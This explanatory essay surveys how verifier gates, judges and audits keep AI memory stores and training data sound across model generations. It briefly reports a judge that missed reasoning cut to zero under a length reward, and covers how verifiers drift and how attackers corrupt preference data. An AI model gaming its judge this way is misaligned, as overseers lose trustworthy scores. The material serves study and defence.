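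GPT-4o scored 70.5 per cent on finding contract clauses with the lessons in its instructions and 61.9 per cent without them, on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous words. Four lessons from 50 documents raised the score by 6.7 points, while 20 lessons from 400 documents, with only one of the system's five quality controls in use, raised it by 1.0. Each comparison rests on a single run.

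### What a gate lets through and what it loses

In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested a gate for the facts that an agent saves from conversations. A model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how well the relevant context supports a candidate fact, and the gate admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7. To create errors, they changed one detail in a true fact, for example replacing Sweden with Germany as the country someone had moved from. They then ran both versions through the gate.

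Zhang and Li used 50 such pairs from long conversations and 41 from shorter ones, where speakers mostly stated facts about themselves outright. The counts below follow from the rates they report. Two of the models used a threshold that rose from 0.4 towards 0.8 as the memory filled.

| Model running the gate | Long: true facts admitted, of 50 | Long: false facts admitted, of 50 | Short: true facts admitted, of 41 | Short: false facts admitted, of 41 |
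|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 38 | 22 |
| Gemma4-31B | 30 | 7 | 38 | 14 |
| Llama4-Scout | 26 | 11 | 39 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 18 |

With all four models, the gate reduced contamination, the share of admitted facts that were false, from 50 per cent without a gate to between 19 and 40 per cent. But on the shorter conversations Llama4-Scout still admitted nearly two thirds of the false facts, and on the long ones Qwen rejected 42 per cent of the true facts. Zhang and Li explain that the gate required explicit support, while the speakers had often only implied a fact or scattered it over many turns. Qwen's rejection rate was measured on 50 pairs, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 30 to 55 per cent.

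The number of true facts such a gate rejects for each false one depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate facts are false, and the gate has Qwen's error rates from the long conversations. It would reject 35 of the false facts and 399 of the true ones. The share of false facts would fall from 5 per cent to 2.7 per cent, but the gate would reject more than eleven true facts for every false one. That may be worthwhile for a list of drug allergies that a nurse will check, but probably not for a record of somebody's hobbies.

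The test was also easier for the gate than real use would be. Before it began, the researchers bypassed the gate to put the true version of every tested fact into the memory that the gate searched for support. The gate therefore had to detect that a false claim conflicted with a memory that was already correct. If the memory had held the false version, the same comparison might have led the gate to reject the correction. The test also didn't show the harm of wrongly rejecting true facts, because those facts were already in the memory.

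On a third, artificial set of facts, contamination fell to 1.2 per cent and the gate admitted every true fact. Zhang and Li treat this as an upper bound on the gate's performance, since the facts came from five short, unambiguous texts and a model from the verifier's own family wrote the errors. Increasing the number of ratings per fact from one to ten raised precision by at most one or two points, which is consistent with a model repeating its mistakes. Without a gate, contamination stayed at 50 per cent for all 100 turns of the test, because the researchers supplied equal numbers of true and false facts and the agent did not write new entries based on old ones. The experiment shows how well a gate filters a steady inflow of errors, but does not test a loop in which errors produce more errors.

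A perfect score on a small test proves much less than it seems to. In the system of Jo (2026), in *The Brain That Goes Quiet*, a large model reads documents and writes answers into a store, and a small model on a laptop later delivers them. Jo tested the gate between the two on 16 entries. It blocked all 10 that he had corrupted and admitted all 6 sound ones. If a gate misses a share m of such errors, it blocks ten in a row with probability

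(1 − m)^10.

This probability is 5 per cent when m is 0.26, so a gate that misses 26 per cent of errors would get a perfect score one time in twenty. The test therefore can't rule out miss rates up to about 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. By the same reasoning, the six admissions can't rule out a gate that rejects up to 39 per cent of sound entries. To show at the same confidence level that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, Jo would need to test 299 corrupted entries without a single miss.

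Jo concludes only that the gate works at its current setting. He adds that the planted errors were fairly explicit, that subtler ones would probably get through more often, and that the verifier is itself a language model. He does not disclose how the verifier works, so nobody else can check whether it shares blind spots with the model that writes the entries.

### Filtering at writing or at reading

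A system can store every document and filter the passages that each search returns, instead of screening documents before storing them. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its write-time gate scores each entry on its source's reputation, a label for the source's reliability, and the entry's novelty, meaning how much it differs from what the store already holds. In its read-time filter, a model judges each retrieved passage before a separate model call writes the answer. The hardest tests had eight false entries for every true one.

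| Facts in the store | No filter | Filter at reading | Gate at writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial set | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Invented drug measurements | 32.0% | 80.2% | 96.6% |
| Claims from recent scientific papers | 45.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| Wikipedia facts | 72.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% |

The percentages show how many answers were correct. The first row shows the largest difference but is the least reliable, because it comes from one run on a store with very few true facts. Still, the filter failed there for a general reason. A read-time filter can choose only among the passages the search returns, eight in this study, so it cannot find a true one if all of them are false. On Wikipedia facts the two methods differed by less than two percentage points, because the model had already learned much about the countries and famous people involved and could identify the false statements.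 Apart from the small artificial set, the gate's advantage was largest on the invented measurements, about which the model could have learned nothing in training.

However, the write-time gate's success depends on its labels. In the artificial set, the researchers gave true facts reputable sources and false ones disreputable sources, so the label alone gave perfect accuracy, while novelty alone gave 58 per cent. On the Wikipedia facts, removing the label reduced accuracy only from 97.8 to 96.4 per cent, but the gate still had the reputation scores. A real store contains false statements from respected sources and true ones from unknown sources. It may also contain a model's claim under the name of a trusted colleague who pasted it in. Novelty is a poor guide in such cases because it favours an invented claim over an accurate confirmation of a known fact.

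The gate uses no model calls to score an entry and one per answer, whereas the read-time filter uses nine per answer. But the gate screens each entry only once, using what is known at the time, while a read-time filter can take the question and the current date into account. In one comparison, using both gave the highest accuracy on Wikipedia facts, 98.2 per cent. On the artificial set, it lowered accuracy from 100 to 93.8 per cent because the read-time filter removed some true facts.

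Zahn and Chana's gate moves rejected entries to an archive instead of deleting them, so a keeper can restore a fact if better evidence turns up. This seems worth the storage, given how many true facts Zhang and Li's gate rejected.

### When a true entry becomes false

Even a perfect gate would admit entries that later go out of date. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) studied this with agents that remember what happened when they took an action in a given situation. Tasks included using a web shop and playing a game in which the agent crosses a frozen lake without falling into a hole. After the agents had built up their memories, the researchers changed the environment. In each of these two tasks, an agent that simply looked up its past experience succeeded in 85 per cent of rounds before the change and in none afterwards.

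GLOVE treats each memory as a hypothesis. When an action leads to an outcome that the stored records make very unlikely, and this happens several times in a row, the agent repeats the action to learn its current effect. It then replaces the old records with the new results. With this procedure, the success rate returned to between 75 and 95 per cent.

The agent needs more repeats when an action's outcomes vary more. If an action always has the same result, one repeat is enough. If it has two possible results, about 220 repeats are enough, according to Yin and Du's formula, to estimate their probabilities to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, though fewer may do. If an action is too costly or dangerous to repeat, GLOVE hides the suspect memory and waits for the same situation to come up again. In one test, this delayed recovery from the 26th round to the 32nd.

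A simpler rule, by which the newest record always replaces the old one, can leave a stale warning in place because the warning prevents the observation that would correct it. In the frozen lake game, the first change made it fatal to step down from a certain square, and the agent recorded this. The second change made the step safe again, but the agent never took it in 381 further moves and failed in all 20 rounds. With GLOVE, the agent succeeded in 15 of 20. The same problem could arise in a store of documents if a supplier is recorded as closed, because nobody who believes the record will phone the supplier.

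The keeper of a document can't check it by repeating an action and has to go back to the source. The keeper can give each entry a date for its next check, early for prices and office-holders and late for historical dates. When a fact has changed, the keeper can link the old entry to its replacement and leave the old one out of ordinary searches. Zahn and Chana do this with "version chains". In their test, a store with these chains answered every question about past facts, such as the name of a company's previous chief executive, while a store that overwrote old entries answered none.

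### Entries that other entries protect

Some false entries survive because many other entries depend on them. In *Memory as Metabolism*, Miteski (2026) calls this entrenchment and discusses it for personal wikis, collections of linked notes that a model maintains for one user. He proposes a design but reports no tests of it. The design protects entries that many others refer to, because deleting one could leave the rest without support. Miteski calls this protection "memory gravity". Its drawback is that a mistaken entry becomes harder to remove as more notes depend on it.

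He proposes two counterweights. First, the system holds new notes in a buffer and regularly compares them with one another and with the wiki. A single note that contradicts a protected entry would probably be quarantined, but three that support each other could together challenge it. The origin of the notes matters here too, because three notes that a model wrote from the same web page are only one piece of evidence.

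The second counterweight is an audit by suspension, in which the system temporarily hides a heavily protected entry and reruns questions whose answers used to draw on it. If the new answers are no worse, the entry loses some protection, and if they are better, the system archives it. Miteski admits that nobody yet knows how sensitive this audit would be.

The audit could miss an error that has been copied into other documents. Suppose the false budget figure has spread from the summary to six reports. Hiding the summary would not change the model's answer, because the model would still find the figure in the reports. The auditor would conclude that the summary is dispensable, and the figure would remain in the reports. An auditor should therefore hide an entry together with everything derived from it. The audit also depends on what counts as a better answer. Miteski judges a personal wiki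 by how useful it is to its user and says that it is not meant to track objective truth. A keeper who does want to track the truth needs test questions whose answers come from outside data.

### When a new model inherits the store

A store of notes usually stays in use after the model that wrote them is replaced. Miteski counts this as an advantage, because a newer model can apply newer knowledge to old notes and may catch their mistakes. But the new model may also interpret the notes differently. For example, "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off" was clear the week it was written, but a model reading it a year later can't tell from the note whether the client ever signed.

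Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, gave 176 artificial notes to models from three families and asked them the same questions about each. The models' factual agreement averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then had a model rewrite the notes to spell out conditions, dates and emotional tone. Factual agreement hardly changed. Agreement on emotional tone rose from 0.68 to 0.73, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for six comparisons.

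The result provides little evidence about whether inheritance causes drift. All three models read notes that none of them had been using, so the study did not test a successor that takes over its predecessor's memory. It also has no baseline for how closely two answers from the same model family would agree, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation. Vadnere and Lonarkar calculate that detecting an effect on facts as small as the one they saw would take 10 to 15 times as many notes.

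A rewrite could succeed in making models agree and still be wrong. If the model that rewrites the note about the deadline wrongly assumes that the client signed, every later model will read an explicit statement that the client signed. The researchers acknowledge this risk and keep the original note beside the new one. They rewrite each note only once, and cite earlier work in which repeated rewriting by a model made an agent's memory worse.

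Rhodes and Kang offer better evidence that one model can benefit from another's memory. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unchanged instructions that Atlas had compiled from GPT-4o's mistakes. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, Claude's combined score for answers and supporting sentences rose from 52.6 to 54.9 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing better supporting sentences. Atlas had derived the lessons from reference answers, so they contained outside information. The new instructions were also longer than the old ones, and there was no comparison at equal length, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the lessons themselves.

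A new model can also corrupt an accurate entry when repeating it. Jo asked his small model to repeat stored answers word for word. It succeeded in all nine attempts when the answer followed a simple marker, but failed in all nine when the same answer was in quotation marks or a common data format. In one longer, repetitive answer, it changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory. If such an answer is saved back to the store, it adds a false entry derived from a correct one.

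Before letting a new model write to an existing document store, the store's maintainers can freeze it, ask the old and new models the same questions, and check every difference between their answers against the sources. The new model can also re-examine the entries that its predecessor admitted, though it will miss any errors that the two models share.

### Encyclopedias with human and model editors

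An encyclopedia is a large grounding store, and Miteski models parts of his design on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors argue about disputed claims on talk pages, where minority views stay visible, and its revision history lets anyone read earlier versions of an article. Reviewers also periodically re-examine prominent articles. Miteski expects an automated system to complete such a cycle faster because it does not have to wait for people to agree.

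That delay has a benefit, though, because an editor who objects to a claim may have read a book that no other editor has. A model that reviews its own notes has the same knowledge in every round. Having many editors stops being a safeguard if they all consult the same chatbot.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025, uses the model Grok to write its articles. A chatbot that cites one of these articles is citing another model's account of the evidence. The article may be accurate and may cite good sources. A gate should check the claim against those sources. A gate that counts the article itself as an independent source can admit a claim that rests only on an earlier model's output.

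## Auditing a gate over several generations

A gate's log records its decision on each item. Those decisions can all be correct while the collection gets worse, because the fault may lie in the mix of items, the verifier, the human judges or another model that contributes to the same data. To find such faults, auditors have to compare samples from successive generations with evidence that the gate does not control.

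### Sound items, less variety

Suppose a gate admits only correct solutions to mathematics problems, and models write more and more of them by the same method. Every solution deserves to pass, but later models see fewer alternatives. A keeper who simply counts the methods may not notice, because a method stays on the list as long as one example remains. The effective number of methods is a more sensitive measure:

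1 / (sum of the squared shares).

Ten equally common methods give 10. If one method supplies 95 per cent of the solutions and the other nine share the rest, the result is 1.1.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a change of about that size took 20 rounds. In each round, an image generator made 10,000 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A rule simulating users who liked aeroplanes chose 5,000 of the pictures, and the generator trained on those. Aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent. When real photographs made up 90 per cent of each training set, the classes stayed nearly equally common.

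Quality scores may not reveal a loss of variety. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, rewarded an image generator for pictures it could easily restore after noise had blurred them. Variety among pictures for the same prompt fell to 0.60 on their measure, compared with 0.91 under a different reward. The score on GenEval, a standard test of whether pictures match their prompts, fell by only 0.3 points.

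The main remedy is a steady supply of outside data, and choosing that data carefully can save money. Wei and colleagues wanted to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8 per cent or more of the output. They assigned each photograph a price, from 1 for an aeroplane to 30 for a frog, and used an algorithm to find a cheap mixture that would meet this target.

| Real photographs | Share of training data | Cost per round | Rarest protected class after 20 rounds |
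|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each class | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal numbers of each class | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The algorithm met the target at a cost one third lower than that of the successful equal mixture. The true saving is probably smaller, because nobody tried equal mixtures between 50 and 80 per cent. Linear interpolation between those two runs suggests that about 67 per cent would have been enough, at a cost of roughly 55,000.

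Another option is to set a quota for each group. This lowers quality somewhat, because the gate has to admit weaker items from groups with few good candidates. It also protects only the groups that someone thought to include.

### A verifier that moves with the corpus

Developers often retrain a verifier to keep up with the material it judges. In the image pipeline of *ImageRSI* (2026), the verifier stays fixed during a task, but between rounds the developers retrain it on records of pictures made and repaired under its supervision. If a verifier learns from items it wrongly admitted, it may come to treat their faults as normal. An audit that uses the latest verifier to compare old and new data could then show an improvement even if the data had not improved.

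Chen and Pan studied an extreme case, in which the generator and the judge share weights, so every update to one also changes the other. Before training, they prepared a fixed set of good and bad pictures. The probability that the judge scored a good picture above a bad one fell from 0.81 before training to 0.63 afterward, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Freezing the judge kept its score on that set at 0.81, but as the generator's output changed, the correlation between the judge's ratings and those of an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. GenEval scores dropped by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The pictures still looked coherent, but a white truck became a van, and a cat turned from the window to face the viewer. Updating the judge with its own labels on new pictures improved agreement only briefly, and peak agreement fell from 0.50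 to 0.19 over five rounds.

Labels from an outside judge may not be enough to prevent drift. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on the language model's latest outputs. An outside judge labels the outputs, but the language model determines which outputs are labelled. Training pushes the language model towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and retraining the reward model on those outputs can reinforce its errors. In small simulations, this was more likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences, and a larger reward model did better.

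The correction marks down an output that the reward model overrates, especially if training on that output would change its score a lot. In blind comparisons on 817 questions, a small Llama model trained this way beat one trained with the ordinary procedure 440 times, lost 256 times and tied 121 times. This version needs the outside judge's opinion of each candidate. Another version avoids that requirement by inferring overrating from how scores change when the reward model is retrained. It won 242 times, lost 201 and tied 374. The outside judge and the final grader were both language models, so the results do not show that people would prefer the corrected answers.

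Other results suggest that some reuse of a model's own judgements is safe. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a small Gemma model judged logic puzzles better after one round of training on data it had judged itself. The researchers asked it about each answer several times and kept only clear majorities. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) used GPT-4o both to write training examples and to check them, and concluded that any self-bias had little practical effect on the data. Neither result covers repeated rounds, during which Chen and Pan's judge lost most of its value.

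It is a warning sign if a verifier's verdicts on a fixed set change, or if its scores rise while outside scores do not. To counter this, Chen and Pan froze the judge after a short warm-up and had an outside panel score one picture in 16, concentrating on those whose scores had risen most since the freeze. This worked significantly better than a comparison method in which an outside judge scored every picture. The panel consisted of three models that score pictures by human preference, so it was independent of the generator but had its own biases. If people did the scoring, even one item in 16 would mean 62,500 judgements per million items.

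### Judges who change with what they see

Human judges can drift too. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions and that AI help makes people's work more alike. In their mathematical model, judges' preferences move a fraction of the way towards the average of the AI's output after every round.

Suppose a model writes in a formal style 60 per cent of the time and an informal style 40 per cent. The judges start indifferent, but in each round a tenth of their preference comes to reflect the mixture they have just seen. A judge who fully preferred one style would pick it 2.7 times as readily as the other. With many candidates to choose from and no outside data, the formal share rises to 65 per cent after five rounds, 80 per cent after ten and 96 per cent after fifteen. If the formal share started at 40 per cent, it would fall to 4 per cent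 after fifteen rounds. If the judges stayed indifferent, the share would stay where it started in both cases.

The outcome can depend on an accident of the starting mixture rather than on what anyone originally wanted. Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, any distinct kind of item can take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the output and the judges' preferences. They also prove that, with enough outside data, every starting point leads to the same end point.

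But their condition for "enough" is too strict to use as a guide. Even for judges with almost no preferences, it limits models to less than a sixth of the data. At the strength of preference in the aeroplane experiment, it limits them to less than one item in ten billion. They note that the condition assumes the worst case, and their loop behaved well with 10 per cent model data.

That experiment is also weak evidence about judges whose preferences change. The simulated users started out preferring only aeroplanes and adopted just 1 per cent of the model's average per round, so users with fixed preferences would have produced nearly the same result. There is evidence that AI changes people's opinions, but this experiment did not measure how much such changes add to drift.

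The people running a gate can measure how exposure to the model changes judges' preferences by including the same set of old output pairs in the judges' work every generation, and showing those pairs to people who rarely use the model. If only the regular judges change their answers, exposure is the likely cause. If both groups change, tastes may have shifted more widely, and the gate should probably follow them. The remedy for exposure is to replace some judges in each generation with less exposed people. These replacements have to be recruited and trained, and they will become harder to find as more people use AI.

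### Several models in one loop

Curating one model's data can also affect other models. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that learn from real data, their own output and each other's output. It examines how curating more of the first model's data affects each model's alignment with its users in the long run. The effect on the first model is the self-influence, and the effect on the second is the cross-influence.

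Each effect compares two directions in the space of a model's weights:

self-influence = g₁ · (S₁h) / (1 − c)

cross-influence = g₂ · (S₂Ch) / (1 − c).

c is the curated share of the first model's data, and h is the direction in which the curated data alone would push that model's weights. The matrix C converts that push into a push on the second model. S₁ and S₂ describe how each model moves before the whole system settles again, and g₁ and g₂ are the directions that would most improve each model's alignment. The dot product is positive if the two directions point broadly the same way and negative if they point broadly opposite ways. Curation that initially pushes in the right direction can still do harm, because S₁ can reverse the push.

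For example, suppose a caption model learns from pictures, and an image model draws pictures from its captions. Curators choose vivid captions, which happen to be less detailed, so each round of curation pushes vividness up by 1 point and detail down by 1. The pictures carry half of any change in detail back to the captions. Each point of detail lost also makes the pictures, and so the next captions, 0.8 points less vivid. In the long run,

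change in detail = 0.5 × change in detail − 1 = −2

change in vividness = 0.8 × (−2) + 1 = −0.6.

The captions became duller even though the curators wanted vivid ones. Zhang and colleagues give a similar two-dimensional example, but with their numbers the models would never settle, because one pattern of error grows 1.64-fold with every full exchange. The caption example does settle, so the reversal does not depend on this flaw.

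An experiment tested the theory with two image generators, one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Each round's data was initially half real and half curated. Adding 2,000 curated pictures to the first generator's 8,000 improved its alignment in the settings where at most 30 per cent of its model-made data came from the other generator, but worsened it in a setting with more exchange. The extra pictures also cut the real share from 50 to 40 per cent, so the test does not isolate the effect of curation. Because the two sets of curators wanted opposite things, the test shows how conflict spreads, but not how common it is.

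In another test, a language model that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts trained only on each other's data. Each model's scores barely changed on its own task but rose on the other's kind of input. An auditor who tested each model only on its usual task would have missed the change.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extended the analysis to any number of models. Each link between two models has a gain, which is the share of the receiver's model-made data that comes from the sender, multiplied by how strongly the receiver amplifies a change. Their stability guarantee holds only if the product of the gains around every closed loop is less than 1. A loop with gains of 0.5, 0.8 and 2 meets this condition because the product is 0.8. If the last gain rises to 3, the product is 1.2 and the guarantee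 no longer holds, however stable the other loops are.

Exchanging data also makes models more alike. Suppose four models each use equal amounts of real and model-made data, and each reproduces its mixture exactly. If each draws equally on the output of all four, the variance between the models falls to a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. If they form two pairs and each model takes 10 per cent of its model-made data from the other pair, up to 69 per cent of that variance can remain.

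Tests with four image generators gave broadly similar results. More model-generated data lowered image quality, and denser exchange between generators generally made their output more similar. Generators that trained alone stayed different partly because they deteriorated in different ways, so an auditor should measure quality as well as diversity. The image experiments used one run per setting.

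A change in one model's score after someone alters another model's data is a sign of harmful coupling. A developer can confirm it by repeating a generation with the other model's contribution held fixed, which requires an extra training run. Giving every model more outside data weakens the coupling, but models from different companies also train on each other's output from the web, and no single developer can add outside data to all of them.

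### When someone games the selection

Some people whose choices decide what enters the data may want to spoil it. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that recruits users to make misleading choices on a rival's service. In their theory, the model still moves towards what honest users want if the covariance between honest and dishonest preferences is positive, which happens when both groups tend to favour the same items. If the covariance is negative, the theory no longer guarantees this.

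Suppose honest users make 80 per cent of the choices and favour good text two to one, while the other users always choose something else. With many candidates to choose from and no outside data, good text settles at 60 per cent instead of rising to 100 per cent. If honest users favour it only 1.2 to 1, it disappears. A small group can therefore do the most harm where most people have only mild preferences.

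Wei and Zhang altered 20 per cent of the preference pairs used to select CIFAR-10 pictures. When they chose the pairs deliberately, the generator ended up producing mostly the classes users liked least. With random pairs, it still produced a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes, though results varied between runs. After one round, the average preference score was 6.4 without manipulation and about 5.5 with deliberately chosen pairs. The pictures did not look noticeably worse, so a check on image quality would have missed the manipulation.

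Adding real photographs brought the mix of classes closer to that of the originals, but not to what users preferred. Filtering out unusual choices is also a weak defence, because it can remove the honest preferences of a minority, and an attacker can evade it by keeping each change small. The experiments assumed the attacker knew how many altered choices would reach the training data, which would be hard to know in practice.

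To detect manipulation, a keeper can pay a panel of verified users to judge a random sample of the candidates the public judged. If the panel and the public keep disagreeing, especially because of a few groups of accounts, the keeper has grounds to suspend those choices. The panel has to represent minorities well, or the keeper will mistake their taste for an attack.

### Sources that lead back to a model

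Web sources can agree because they all repeat one model's claim. If a chatbot invents a company's founding date and five websites copy it, a gate that only compares entries with their cited sources will accept the date.

The surveys of AI text on the web count pages that models wrote, so they do not show how many claims originated only with a model. A typical sign of such a claim is a group of sources that share a distinctive mistake or cite only one another. An auditor should also suspect the model if there is no trace of a claim before a model first made it, although some true facts reach the web late.

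The remedy is to trace each citation back to a measurement, an official record or someone who was there. If the trail stops before reaching one of these, the keeper should not count the source as independent support. At five minutes per link, a chain of four takes 20 minutes, so a keeper has time to do this only for important claims and a random sample. A source published before language models existed does not need tracing for this purpose, but it cannot support a claim about recent events.

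### An audit for every generation

Most of these failures leave signs outside the gate's own log. A keeper can look for them with the following procedure:

1. Before the first generation, set aside a reference set that people have checked against outside evidence. Never train on it, and search each new corpus for copies. Open only part of it in each generation, because repeatedly choosing models by their scores on the same questions gradually fits them to those questions.
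2. Write new questions about events that happened after the data were collected. Show the gate true reports of these events and altered versions of them. If it rejects true reports because they conflict with older entries, it is keeping the corpus out of date. Ask the latest model the same questions without any documents, and treat confident, detailed answers as a sign of model-internal content.
3. Search for a fixed list of rare items, such as uncommon diseases and dialect words. A random sample will not do, because 1,140 documents have only an 11 per cent chance of including something found in one document in 10,000.
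4. Draw random samples of admitted and rejected items. Hide the gate's decisions and the authors' identities, and have people check the items against outside evidence. The admitted items show which errors get through, and the rejected ones show what the gate wrongly removes.
5. Keep the audit's verifier out of the loop. Do not train it on admitted items or use it to select training data. Update it only with new outside labels, and run the old and new versions on the reference set before switching.
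6. Set thresholds for stopping and rolling back before anyone sees the results, and finish the audit before the next model starts training. OpenAI found the cause of its goblins too late to correct the training of GPT-5.5.

Where human checking costs too much, other models can do part of it. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used one Llama model to mark answers, then had two judges from other model families re-mark some of them to rule out one judge's systematic errors. This comparison can expose one judge's quirks, but not mistakes that all three share. The researchers also ran the original judge on fixed hardware and software, which made its verdicts almost perfectly repeatable.

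A keeper might stop admissions if the share of unsupported entries is significantly higher than in the first generation, or if the effective number of topics has fallen by a fifth. If the unsupported share has doubled, the keeper could go back to the last version of the corpus and verifier that passed, and retrain any model that used a later version. For a grounding store, the keeper also has to remove documents derived from the bad entries.

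### How many items to check

Suppose 2 per cent of entries in the first generation have no outside support, and the keeper wants to know if the share has risen to 4 per cent. The approximate number of items to check in each generation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. With 0.02 and 0.04, the answer is about 1,140. The auditor would expect to find about 23 unsupported entries in the first sample and 46 in the second. At ten minutes per entry, each sample takes 190 hours.

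If the keeper tests ten later generations, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40 per cent. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent for each test keeps the overall chance at or below 5 per cent but requires more items.

| Rise from 2% to | Items per generation, 5% false alarms | Items per generation, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 | 6,480 |
| 4% | 1,140 | 1,930 |
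| 6% | 370 | 630 |

The formula assumes that entries are independent. If they come in groups of five rewrites of the same document, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs three times as many entries. Sampling one entry per source document avoids most of this extra work, provided the provenance records show which entries came from the same document.

Slow drift can be missed when each generation is compared only with the previous one. If the unsupported share rises by 0.3 percentage points per generation, detecting the first increase would take about 37,000 items per generation. After seven generations the share is 4.1 per cent, and a sample of 1,140 would probably be enough to detect the difference from the first generation. The keeper should therefore compare each generation with both the first and the previous one.

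An audit with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling will miss it one time in five. If the tests are independent, two audits in a row will both miss it one time in 25. The last version that passed may therefore be faulty, and a team that saved only that version may have no safe one to restore.

### What developers disclose

Some developers report weaknesses in their own judges. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that scored 90.8 on a standard test, compared with 87.3 for a much larger model. The developers say that they have not checked the judge against the preferences of Indian-language speakers, and that models supplied the labels for the comparison. They also attribute 4.6 points of apparent quality to the judge's output convention.

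*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* reports a clear example of a change that the judge could not detect. The judge never saw the model's hidden reasoning, and a reward for the shortest reasoning cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. The reasoning was hidden to avoid biasing the judge, which can be sensible, but somebody then has to monitor the reasoning separately.

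The same developers tried training with 70 per cent of prompts scored by the judge and 30 per cent by a check against a definite right answer. The training method discarded groups of answers that all passed or all failed the definite check, because they gave no basis for comparison. This removed 35 to 49 per cent of the groups scored by the check and none of those scored by the judge. The check's share of the training data therefore fell from the planned 30 per cent to between 18 and 22 per cent. An outsider who knew only the plan would overestimate how much of the training used the definite check.

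Disclosures like these help readers judge a particular result, but they do not let outsiders repeat an audit. Outsiders would need the developer to release random samples of admitted and rejected items, the verifier's version and the origin of its training data, the results for each generation, and the thresholds set in advance. The leading developers of closed models do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot draw the samples themselves. OpenAI's account of the goblins is unusually detailed about how one trait spread, but the investigation it describes began after the trait had become noticeable. Outsiders cannot tell from the account how many less noticeable traits have spread in the same way.
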